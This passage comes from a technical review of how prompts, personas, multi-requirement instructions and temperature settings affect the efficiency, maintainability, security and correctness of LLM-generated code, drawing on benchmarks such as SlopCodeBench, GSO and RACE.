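The eight chosen prompts cut energy use by 34% to 49% in the initial trial, but by only 9% to 25% in the full Python test. Picking the best of 21 prompts favours those that happened to do well on the trial problems. Two of the three models in the trial were also among the three that later improved the most. A developer who tries many prompts on a few programs should likewise expect smaller savings on other programs.

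Earlier studies were just as inconsistent. Rekhi and colleagues report that Cappendijk and colleagues found energy savings of up to 59.7% on some problems, but also a prompt that increased energy use more than fourfold. Apsan and colleagues found that the best prompt depended on the machine that ran the code. The literature review *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still know little about which prompt features consistently save energy while preserving correctness.

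None of these savings account for the energy needed to generate the code. Rekhi and colleagues note that their prompts used significantly more tokens, so a program that runs only a few times may never save enough energy to offset the extra used to generate it.

### When broken programs disappear from the score

Researchers usually measure speed only on programs that pass their tests, because the running time of a wrong program means little. As with maintainability, this can make a harmful prompt look helpful. Suppose a model given a plain prompt solves eight easy tasks with programs that each score 90 for speed, and two hard tasks with programs that each score 40. If asking for faster code leaves the eight easy programs unchanged and breaks the two hard ones, the average speed score of the passing programs rises from 80 to 90, even though no program became faster.

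| Method of scoring | Plain prompt | Request for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all passing programs | 80 | 90 |
| Average over tasks solved with both prompts | 90 | 90 |
| Average over all tasks, with failures as zero | 80 | 72 |

The first method shows a gain of ten points even though no program became faster. Liu and colleagues avoid this false gain by comparing only tasks solved both ways, but that leaves out the two broken programs, so the pass rate has to be reported alongside the comparison. Counting failures as zero includes the broken programs but combines correctness and speed in one score.

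Rekhi and colleagues kept only the problems that every model solved with every prompt, which left 537 of 878 in Python and 607 in C++. Their energy figures therefore can't show whether a prompt broke programs. In Python, 76% of the easy problems remained but only 42% of the hard ones. Since the savings were greatest on hard problems, the average saving could be quite different on the full set.

Averaging speed-ups can mislead even when every program works. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose code is half as fast as a rival's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speed-up is 1.495, although its code is nearly always slower.

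### Faster by the clock, but not by instruction count

Whether a technique improves efficiency can depend on the measure used. Kadam tested 22 published techniques for efficient code on Gemma 4 31B, many of them more elaborate than a prompt. On EffiBench, a set of LeetCode problems, all 22 produced code with a shorter running time than code from a plain single call. Only 9 improved the EvalPerf score, which is based on instruction counts.

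Timing noise alone is unlikely to explain the speedups. Only two of the 44 techniques meant to improve other qualities produced faster code on EffiBench, whereas noise alone would have made about half of each group look faster. Some programs may really finish sooner without executing fewer instructions, for example by dividing work among several processor cores.

Lost correctness may explain part of the difference. EvalPerf takes its tasks from HumanEval and a similar older set, MBPP. On the extended versions of those benchmarks, 58 of the 66 techniques in Kadam's full comparison had a lower pass rate than the plain call. Because a failing program gets no credit on EvalPerf, a technique could speed up the programs that still work and score lower overall. The two results also come from different tasks, so they can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the measure itself.

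Efficiency benchmarks compare programs against different reference points. *EffiPair* (2026), which gives models feedback from running their code, was tested on three of them. EvalPerf compares a program with the nearest slower reference solution, Mercury scores it by its place in the range of running times for the task, and ENAMEL compares it with an expert's solution. The same improvement can therefore look large on one benchmark and small on another.

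### Speeding up a whole project

In a large project, an agent has to find the slow code before improving it, and other parts of the program may rely on details of its behavior. *GSO* (2025) gives agents a codebase and a performance test, and bases the target speed on a human developer's change. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine widely used libraries. Each task has a slow workload, an expert's improvement and tests for the code the expert changed. Both require the agent to keep the project working.

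Kadam reports that in early results, leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks and achieved, on average, less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up on SWE-fficiency. A failure on GSO can mean that the agent broke something or that the code is still too slow, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often agents broke code in making it faster.

More capable models are better at optimising existing projects. Across the thirteen models that Kadam tested in 2026, the pass rate on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks in real projects, correlates at 0.95 with results on GSO and 0.98 with results on SWE-fficiency. The correlation between correctness and efficiency on short functions is only 0.22. GSO and SWE-fficiency include explicit instructions to make code faster, and doing so takes many of the same skills as any other change to a large codebase. A stronger model may therefore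 be a good choice for optimising an existing project even if the new functions it writes are no faster than a weaker model's.

The SWE-fficiency result is also more trustworthy than GSO's. In the replays, 83% of SWE-fficiency's official speed-ups held up every time, while only 38% of GSO's were confirmed.

Agents still often break working projects when they try to improve them. Kadam cites SWE-NFI, a benchmark for non-functional improvements in general, where at best 70.0% of an agent's valid changes both improved the code and kept it working.

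## Asking for readable and maintainable code

When a prompt asks for clean or maintainable code, models often add comments, extra checks and small helper functions. These additions can make the code easier or harder to read, and the usual measures don't always reflect the difference. In experiments, such prompts have sometimes reduced the number of maintainability issues and sometimes increased it.

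### A maintainability persona

A persona is a line in the prompt that gives the model a role. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, tested one along with four other additions to a plain request:

- the persona of a developer who follows best practices for maintainability, "such as avoiding code smells and writing simple and clean code"
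- an instruction to think step by step and explain the answer
- two examples of an input and the expected output
- the function's signature, which is the line with its name and parameters
- a list of packages that the function can use

A code smell is a sign of poor style or structure, such as an unused variable. Each addition can be included or left out, which gives 32 different prompts. The researchers applied all 32 to 221 functions from real Python projects, creating a set of 7,072 prompts called CodePromptEval. They ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B at a temperature of 0.2. They then used Pylint to count smells in the functions that passed their tests.

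GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 47.1% with only the step-by-step instruction to 57.5% with the signature and the examples. The signature made the clearest difference. Without it, the models often got the number or order of arguments wrong. The persona had no statistically significant effect on the correctness of any model's code.

The pattern was different for code smells. When the prompt added only the input-output examples, 71% of GPT-4o's working functions lacked a docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function. When the prompt combined the persona, the step-by-step instruction and the package list, 22% lacked one. Prompts with examples or a signature also led to more of the serious findings, such as undefined variables.

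Khojah and colleagues conclude that users face a trade-off between correctness and maintainability. The evidence for the persona is thin, because the slightly lower correctness they report could be due to chance and the 22% comes from three additions at once. There is also no obvious reason why a signature should make code messier. A signature may let a model solve harder tasks, whose longer solutions then count towards the average, but Khojah and colleagues judged the differences too large for this to explain them fully.

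The persona also didn't produce simpler code than a plain prompt. The researchers compared the cyclomatic complexity (number of separate paths through the code) of each working function with that of the human-written original. The table shows roughly how likely the generated function was to be the more complex of the two, so 50% means no difference.

| Model | Plain prompt | Persona |
|---|---|---|
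| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 38.4% | 40.8% |

With or without the persona, the models wrote slightly simpler code than people did. Khojah and colleagues point out that simpler code may also be less complete, because the human versions may handle unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

### Instructions, personas and self-criticism

*Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, compared five prompting methods: a plain prompt, a quality-focused instruction, a persona, step-by-step reasoning, and having the model criticise and rewrite its own code. Three open models (Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder) solved 378 Python tasks with each method, producing 5,670 programs.

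Simple prompts that stated constraints reduced the density of code smells by 7% to 15%. In one example, a quality-focused prompt led the model to replace outdated library functions and remove unused variables.

Self-criticism consistently made the code worse. One rewrite fixed a security warning about a missing timeout but added so much boilerplate that the fix was hard to find. Another looked more modular because it used constants such as `SPEC_VERSION_V1`, but it never defined them, so Python would stop with an error when it reached them. Dong calls this "hallucinated refactoring".

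Dong judged the programs with analysers, so the results don't show whether the cleaner ones worked. Each code smell also counts equally, however serious it is. Human-written solutions averaged 4.27 smells and the models' solutions 1.77, but the smells in the human code were mostly matters of style, while the models' code often had undefined variables. Some of those variables may be defined elsewhere in the project the task came from, and the rest are real errors.

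### A quality instruction with a single call

Kadam got the opposite result with newer models. With one call per task, an instruction naming the desired quality added 3.99 to 7.11 maintainability issues per thousand lines on all four main models. The plain prompt gave 21 to 29, and the margin of error is about 2. Asking the model to plan the program first also added 1.23 to 7.95 issues per thousand lines.

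The instruction made solutions 9% to 14% longer and added an average of 0.26 to 0.39 issues to each. Length alone can't explain the higher density. For example, a 40-line program with one issue has 25 issues per thousand lines. If the instruction adds four lines and an average of 0.3 issues, the density rises to about 30. If the original lines are unchanged, the four new ones have 75 issues per thousand, three times as many as the rest.

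Other measures hardly changed. Cognitive complexity, which rises with branches and nesting, changed by no more than the margin of error in 11 of 12 comparisons covering the quality instruction, planning and retrieved style guides. Claude Opus 5.5, used as a judge, rated the code from the quality instruction or planning higher in three of eight comparisons, by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did not confirm these differences.

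The plain prompt for these tasks already contained a specific quality requirement, such as a naming style or a maximum length, so the instruction only added a general request for quality. Both Dong and Khojah et al. started from prompts that did not mention quality, which may be why their results look better. The studies also used different models and analysers, and Kadam scored failing programs along with working ones.

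### What the added code does to each measure

The security prompts that Siddeeq and colleagues tested also made every model's programs longer. Training is one possible cause. Kadam cites research on models trained with human feedback, which found that most of the reward gain came from longer answers, but notes that nobody has directly studied how this affects code quality.

In another comparison that Kadam cites, model-written code was shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), however, reports an experiment in which programmers who used a language model wrote significantly longer solutions than those who worked without one. Their code also scored lower on the maintainability index, at 76.1 against 86.0. The index normally penalises length, so the extra length probably explains some of the gap.

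The usual additions affect the measures in different ways:

| Addition | Number of issues | Complexity | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Falls if the function had none | No change | Helps if it explains more than the name does |
| Comment on every step | Usually no change | No change | Usually slows reading |
| Check on the input | Usually no change | Rises with each branch | Helps if the bad input can occur |
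| Helper function | Rises if it lacks a docstring | Average per function can fall | Helps if its name saves reading its contents |

Kadam's complexity figure is an average per function. New checks raise it and simple helper functions lower it, so a model could add many of both and leave the average unchanged.

Huang and colleagues divide the number of issues by the number of lines, which can make padded code look better. A program with two issues in 20 lines has 100 issues per thousand lines, and adding 20 unnecessary lines with no issues lowers that to 50.

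### One function in three versions

Suppose the task is to average a list of ratings, ignoring missing values and anything that isn't positive, and to return 0 if nothing is left. A model might write:

```python
def avg(r):
    """Return the result."""
    t = 0
    n = 0
    for x in r:
        if x is not None:
            if x > 0:
                t += x
                n += 1
    return t / n if n else 0
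```

With its default settings, a current version of Pylint finds nothing wrong with this function. The docstring explains nothing, but it exists, and single-letter names are allowed. Now compare a version written for a human reader:

```python
def is_valid(rating):
    return rating is not None and rating > 0

def average_rating(ratings):
    valid = [rating for rating in ratings if is_valid(rating)]
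    return sum(valid) / len(valid) if valid else 0
```

Most programmers would probably prefer this version. The names make the purpose clear, the nested conditions are gone, and the rule for a valid rating is defined separately. But Pylint's issue count rises from zero to two, or 400 per thousand lines, because neither function has a docstring.

A request for "robust, well-documented code" might then produce this:

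```python
def calculate_average(values):
    """Calculate the average of the values."""
    return sum(values) / len(values)

def average_rating(ratings):
    """Return the average rating."""
    # Return zero if no ratings were provided
    if ratings is None:
        return 0
    # Keep only the valid ratings
    valid = [r for r in ratings if r is not None and r > 0]
    # Return zero if there are no valid ratings
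    if not valid:
        return 0
    # Calculate and return the average
    return calculate_average(valid)
```

The issue count is back to zero, but the code is three times as long, and the comments and docstrings only repeat the code. If a caller passes `None` by mistake, the new check on `ratings` returns 0 and hides the mistake, while the shorter version stops with an error. Most readers would choose the second version, although it has the most issues.

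Such reversals are not typical. In Kadam's sample of 440 programs, human ratings correlated at −0.81 with the number of maintainability issues, so programs with fewer issues generally got better ratings. That sample covers many tasks and four models, so the programs differ widely. But two prompts for the same task may produce versions that differ mainly in docstrings and checks, and then a single rule can determine which version has fewer issues.

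### Code that an agent keeps extending

Maintainability matters when somebody has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for other languages and more complex search patterns. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone will have to rework it. The earlier comparison with 473 open-source projects comes from this benchmark.

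Verbosity here is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 160 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 360, or 44%. If the agent splits the large function into four with a complexity of about 5 each, erosion falls to zero. Adding helper functions can therefore reduce erosion considerably, whether or not the split makes sense to a reader.

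Erosion built up over eight checkpoints in Claude Opus 4.7's code for one problem. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper would have been enough.

Orlanski and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for a correct solution with two that also asked for quality. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, comments a human wouldn't write, trivial wrappers, variables used only once and large numbers of helper methods. The "plan-first" prompt has a similar list and also tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then tidy it up.

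| Model and prompt | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic | 11.2% | 60.7% | 64% | 46% | $0.66 |
| anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 42% | 31% | $0.73 |
| plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 55% | 40% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, basic | 10.7% | 62.8% | 51% | 33% | $0.72 |
| anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 28% | 24% | $0.90 |
| plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 39% | 30% | $0.83 |
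| GPT-5.5, basic | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 21% | 21% | $1.68 |
| plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 29% | 25% | $1.61 |

Both prompts reduced erosion and verbosity for all three models, and anti-slop reduced them more. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code came close to the open-source projects' average verbosity of 19% and had less erosion than their average of 34%. The prompt may have worked better than Kadam's instruction because it specified what to leave out. It also had an advantage on the verbosity score, which penalises some of the things the prompt lists, such as single-use variables.

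Neither prompt did much to slow the decline, and quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. A lower starting point still helps, because agents' verbosity normally grows by 1.4 points per checkpoint. GPT-5.5's 11-point reduction therefore offsets about eight checkpoints of growth, which is as many as the longest problems have.

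The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to the decline. After the first checkpoint, it includes an instruction to focus only on the new features, which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the code also got worse with the plan-first prompt, which includes a clean-up instruction every time.

The loss in correctness is uncertain. The share of checkpoints where every test passed fell by an average of 2.4 points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. Most of the anti-slop loss comes from GPT-5.5, which fell from 29 fully correct checkpoints to 18, while GPT-5.3 Codex lost none. Tests for old features also apply at every later checkpoint, so one early mistake can cause failures at several checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues left those tests out, GPT-5.5 still lost 4.1 points with anti-slop, but GPT-5.4 gained 2.0.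 Each figure comes from a single run.

Some of the loss could be a real trade-off. The hidden tests cover error handling, and an agent that tries to avoid unnecessary checks may leave out a necessary one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Orlanski and colleagues also examined whether messy code made the next change harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Later checkpoints have longer programs and higher costs, so length may not be what raises the cost. But if it is, a quality prompt that lengthens a program could also make it more expensive to change.

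## Asking for several qualities in one prompt

Developers usually want several of these qualities at once, and sometimes these don't conflict. The short rewrite of the email function, for example, was correct, secure, fast and readable. Getting a model to write such code from one prompt is harder, because the model has to meet every requirement in the same program, and asking for one quality often changes the others.

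### Five requirements at once

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RACE, a benchmark that adds requirements to ordinary programming problems. In one test, each prompt contained two to five of these requirements: naming style, length limits, comments, the number of functions, and efficiency. None of them concerned security. The share of programs that passed their tests and met every requirement fell as the number of requirements grew, and with all five it was close to zero for almost all the models.

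Much of this decline could occur even if the requirements don't conflict, because each added requirement is another chance to fail. A model that meets each of five independent requirements 60% of the time will meet all five only 8% of the time. One difficult requirement can also lower the success rate for the whole set. Every five-requirement prompt that Zheng and colleagues used specified the number of functions. When that was the only requirement, GPT-4o wrote correct programs with the right number of functions for 35% of the problems.

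Some combinations may also have been impossible to satisfy. One length limit allowed 20 lines per function, so a solution that needs 18 lines of code in a single function would have no room for three lines of comments.

These were models from 2024, and newer ones can follow long lists at least in part, as they did with SlopCodeBench's anti-slop prompt.

### How a request for one quality changes the others

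Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, had GPT-5.4 solve the 164 HumanEval problems with no quality request and with each of four one-line requests. The table shows averages over ten wordings of each request. "Style findings" are violations of Pylint's coding conventions, and the last column is calculated from the total number of lines.

| Request | Passed extended tests | Style findings per ten lines | Code smells per ten lines | Lines per program |
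|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 1.85 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Performance | 82.8% | 0.88 | 0.04 | 17 |
| Error handling | 81.0% | 0.57 | 0.05 | 26 |
| Avoiding code smells | 84.6% | 0.67 | 0.02 | 17 |
| Readability | 84.9% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 19 |

All four requests cut the density of style findings by more than half, including the two that had nothing to do with style. The error-handling request cut it slightly more than the readability request did. Much of the drop, however, comes from the programs being longer. With the error-handling request, the density fell by more than two thirds, but the figures work out to a fall of only about a fifth in findings per program, from about 1.9 to 1.5.

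The side effects were less favourable in an earlier experiment with older models. *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models on HumanEval and the similar MBPP. On MBPP, asking for performance raised the density of style findings in GPT-3.5's code by 74% but hardly changed it in GPT-4o's. Asking GPT-4o for error handling made its code 19% slower on HumanEval but 6% faster on MBPP.

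A prompt could worsen even the quality it asked for. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for better performance increased the average running time of its HumanEval programs by 40%, although the result varied widely with the wording.

### One quality at a time in real projects

Sun and colleagues looked for such side effects in larger projects. They used SWE-agent to run Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o on 300 real issues from Python projects, and kept the 17 that all three models solved. They then gave each model its own patch for each issue and asked it to improve one quality. The prompts for security and maintainability included CodeQL's findings, while those for running time and memory only stated the goal.

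Every prompt included an instruction to put functional correctness first if a trade-off arose, but many of the new patches failed. The table shows how many of the 17 still solved the issue.

| Model | Maintainability | Security | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 13 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Of the 59 failures behind this loss, 24 were malformed patches that the software couldn't apply, a problem that has little to do with code quality. The researchers didn't run a second round without a quality request, so it is unclear how many of the other 35 patches would have failed anyway.

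The largest side effect was on GPT-4o's memory use. When the prompt asked for speed, all ten working patches ran faster, but their memory use rose from 21–111 MB to 168–223 MB. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. A measurement problem seems more likely, because short patches for ten different issues would be unlikely to all push memory use into the same narrow range. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same request lowered memory use.

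The running times are doubtful too. On one Django issue, the tests took 39 seconds with GPT-4o's original patch and about 14 seconds with each of the patches it wrote when asked for speed, maintainability or memory efficiency. A change in the test conditions would explain this better than three equally successful optimisations.

The CodeQL findings give some evidence of smaller side effects:

- Asking for security increased the number of maintainability findings in four of DeepSeek's 12 working patches, in one case from 2 to 11, and reduced it in none.
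- Asking for maintainability added security findings on at least four issues across the three models and removed them on one.
- Asking for speed reduced maintainability findings in seven of DeepSeek's 14 working Django patches and increased them in none. With GPT-4o, the same request increased them in four of ten and reduced them in one.

Most of these changes involve only a few findings, and the speed request had opposite effects on two models. The results are a good reason to recheck the other qualities after improving one, but they can't be used to predict which of them will change.

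### Writing a whole application

Instructions can affect quality even when they don't mention it. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of 38 existing Python projects and had them write each application from scratch. They compared a plain request with three strategies for getting a working application, using GPT-5.2. Scores are percentages, and the overall quality score is a weighted average of the five columns after it.

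| Strategy | Functional tests | Overall quality | Maintainability | Security | Robustness | Efficiency | Resource use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.8 | 57.1 | 33.9 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Repair using generated tests | 37.7 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 78.9 | 63.7 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| Repair of missing dependencies | 40.2 | 49.9 | 36.1 | 84.2 | 67.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| Planning first | 41.2 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 14.4 | 25.3 |

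Planning lowered the functional test score by only 0.6 points but the overall quality score by 7.5 points. Efficiency and resource use account for about three quarters of the drop in quality. However, an application that fails the tests used to measure either of these scores zero on that measure. Some of the applications may therefore have failed the tests rather than run slowly, so the table is weak evidence that planning produces inefficient code.

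### Wording, detail and format

Small changes in wording can determine whether a request for quality breaks a program. Lin and colleagues describe a function that counts the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Without a request for speed, GPT-3.5 checked every number, which was too slow for large n. It wrote an incorrect formula when told to "optimize for performance", giving 28 for two-digit numbers instead of 18. When the prompt said "keep performance in mind" instead, it wrote the correct formula, 18 × 10^(n − 2) for n above 1.

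Requests for error handling caused the largest losses in this experiment. On MBPP, they lowered GPT-3.5's average pass rate from 67.8% to 42.9%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points between the ten wordings. GPT-4o's pass rate fell less, from 74.4% to 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Pereira tested whether a more detailed request would help. The first version was a single line. The second was a paragraph with explicit constraints and acceptance criteria, based on the ISO/IEC 25010 quality standard. The third presented the paragraph's content as JSON. Comparing all three separates the effect of the added detail from the effect of the format.

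| Request | Passed extended tests: one line | Paragraph | JSON | Style findings per ten lines: one line | Paragraph | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 82.8% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Error handling | 81.0% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Avoiding code smells | 84.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Readability | 84.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

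The added detail reduced style findings for every request but did not reliably make the code more correct. It significantly lowered the pass rate when the request was for error handling. The format made no significant difference to correctness, so a team can use whichever format suits its tools.

The detailed requests also gave more consistent results. For performance, the standard deviation of the style findings fell from 0.12 with one-line requests to 0.04 with either type of detailed request. But this comparison favours the detailed requests, because their ten versions shared most of their text. The one-line versions differed much more from each other, so we would expect the resulting code to vary more.

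Wording also affects results for whole applications. When Pan and colleagues clarified the descriptions, GPT-5.2's functional score rose from 41.8% to 49.7%, and only paraphrasing them raised it to 49.2%. Both changes were larger than the effect of any of the three strategies. Researchers who test only one wording can easily mistake the effect of a phrase for the effect of asking for a quality.

### Why a combined request fails

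Requirements may conflict outright, so that no program can meet them all. A reference solution that meets them all rules this out.

A model can also neglect some requirements when it gets them together, even though it could meet any of them alone. Suppose it meets each of three requirements 80% of the time when given that requirement alone. If the requirements don't affect each other, it should meet all three about 51% of the time. A much lower rate on tasks with a known solution would suggest that the requirements interfere with each other. To check whether the number of instructions is the problem, researchers could replace one requirement with an unrelated one of similar length and see whether compliance with the others changes.

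A third possibility is that a requirement is too vague to check, so the model and the evaluator interpret it differently. The same problem affects ordinary programming benchmarks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench, in which annotators marked 38.3% of the sampled tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. If vagueness is the cause, replacing "readable" with a specific rule should improve compliance even if the prompt keeps all its other requirements.

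Pereira's results fit this explanation for style but not for error handling, where more detail made the code less correct. The detailed requests led to more exception handling, which can make code fail tests that expect a specific output. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a function was supposed to return `False` for three lengths that can't form a triangle. When asked for error handling, the model wrote code that raised an exception instead. The two requirements were compatible, since returning `False` is also a way to handle bad input, but the general request didn't specify that method.

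RACE can't distinguish between these three explanations because it doesn't accompany its combined results with reference solutions that meet all five requirements. Vagueness is probably the least important of the three in RACE, since its rules were mostly easy to check.

### Ranking, thresholds or separate passes

Ranking the requirements is most useful when they conflict. For example, a developer who asks for a faster version of Django's deliberately slow password check should state that security comes first. But the model may not follow the ranking. Sun and colleagues' prompts put correctness first, and many patches still failed.

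Measurable thresholds help when a requirement is vague. For the email function, a developer could ask for a single database query regardless of the number of users, with the name passed as a parameter. Both conditions are easy to check, and they don't conflict. A threshold for a proxy, such as function length, is riskier because a model can meet it by splitting the code at arbitrary points.

Asking for one quality per pass keeps each request short, but each pass can break the program. Lin and colleagues compared this approach with asking for everything in the first prompt. On HumanEval, the average pass rate was 84.6% with no quality request, 81.7% when the first prompt also asked for fewer code smells, and 72.4% when the model made that improvement in a second pass. The second pass left fewer smells, 0.06 per ten lines compared with 0.10 for the single prompt. When the request was for better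 performance, the single prompt produced more correct programs and reduced running time more.

These models were older and revised their code without test results. Repeated passes with tests may work better if the developer reruns all the checks each time. Otherwise, a pass for speed could remove input validation that an earlier pass added for security.

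## Choosing temperature, reasoning effort and decoding constraints

Decoding settings determine how the software picks the next token from the model's scores. Temperature is the easiest to adjust, but studies disagree about whether raising it makes code more or less secure. Stronger controls act on particular tokens or on the model's weights, and usually require an open model.

### One choice at different temperatures

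Suppose a model is writing the email function and has reached the point where the name goes into the database query. It has three candidates. Pasting the name into the command works but is insecure, and has a score of 2. A placeholder works and is secure, with a score of 1. The last candidate breaks the program and has a score of 0. If nothing else can go wrong, the temperature formula gives these probabilities:

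| Temperature | Works but insecure | Works and secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increases the joint rate (the share of programs that are both correct and secure) from 0% to 31%, but lowers the pass rate from 100% to 81%. If the placeholder had the top score instead, the same change would lower the joint rate from 100% to 51%. A higher temperature makes the model pick its top choice less often, so it improves security only when that choice is insecure.

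Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the two working candidates add up to 91%, so top-p drops the broken one and the placeholder's share rises to 27%. At a temperature of 2, the working candidates add up to only 81%, so the broken one stays. A top-p of 0 leaves only the top token, just as a temperature of 0 does. Because the two settings overlap, changing one at a time makes it easier to see what each does.

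A model samples hundreds of tokens to write a typical program, so small risks accumulate. If each of 300 tokens has a 0.1% chance of breaking the program, 74% of programs avoid breaking. If the chance is 0.5%, only 22% do. This is the main argument for a low temperature when a user wants a single program.

### One attempt or ten

A low temperature can be a disadvantage when the user makes many attempts. For example, at a temperature of 0 a model might always solve one task and never solve another, so it solves half the tasks however often the user repeats the request. At a higher temperature, it might solve the easy task 80% of the time and the hard one 15% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds slightly less often, at 47.5% on average, but the chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts averages 90%.

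In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) found something similar with GPT-4o. They asked it to write each of 548 Java methods ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2). Developers had added these methods to public projects after the model's training data ended. The share of answers that compiled and passed the tests barely changed, from 36.4% at 0 to 37.7% at 2. But at 1.2 and 2 the model solved more of the methods at least once, including nearly all those it had solved at lower temperatures.

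At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o failed all ten attempts to write a method that checks whether the rows of a matrix differ in length. It repeated the same few mistakes, such as changing a variable's name halfway through. It solved the task at the two higher temperatures.

Surprisingly, a temperature of 2 did not harm single answers. The top-p of 0.95 probably helped by removing the least likely tokens. Donato and colleagues also varied top-p and concluded that it affected the results much more than temperature did, although most studies report only temperature.

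### Does a higher temperature make code more secure?

The boldest claim that temperature affects security comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. They gave eight older open models 81 security-sensitive prompts at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a program as secure if it compiled and static analysers found no fault in it. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the rate of secure programs rose by an average of 34 percentage points for the unmodified models, and from 36% to 80% for CodeGen2 16B.

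Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of code generated at high temperature. The most likely code repeats common habits from the training data, many of them insecure. Secure constructions that were rare in the training data appeared in 28.7% of the output at high temperature and 12.4% at temperature 0.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, found the opposite. DeepGuard is a technique that retrains a model on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs and then nudges its choice of tokens. These are the results for Seed-Coder-8B, an open model, with DeepGuard:

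| Temperature | Pass rate | Secure rate | Conditional security | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.7% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 68.9% |

The two studies use different measures, but this explains only part of the conflict. Lee and colleagues' rate doesn't require a program to do its job, and the pass rate accounts for about 70% of the fall in DeepGuard's joint rate. However, DeepGuard's secure rate also ignores correctness, and it still fell by 4.5 points.

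The models' starting points probably matter too. With DeepGuard, 93% of the programs were already secure at a temperature of 0.1, so extra randomness had much more room to lower that share than to raise it. For example, if a secure token scores 0.2 higher than its only rival, the software picks it 88% of the time at 0.1 but only 56% at 0.8. Lee and colleagues' unmodified models started between 27% and 42%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

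That doesn't explain all of their results. They also trained versions of each model on secure code. With the method they recommend, six of the eight trained models scored lower than the original at a temperature of 0, but all eight scored higher at 1. If training had made secure code the most likely output, the benefit should have been clear at 0. Small models tend to repeat themselves at a temperature of 0, which can leave code unfinished and unable to compile. Lee and colleagues write that the effect remains when they control for compilation, but they report compilation rates only for all six temperatures combined.

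There are other reasons to doubt the size of the gain:

- CodeGen2 16B's rates at the six temperatures average 62.3%, but the overall rate for what should be the same programs is 67.3%. CodeLlama 7B's figures differ by almost seven points in the other direction.
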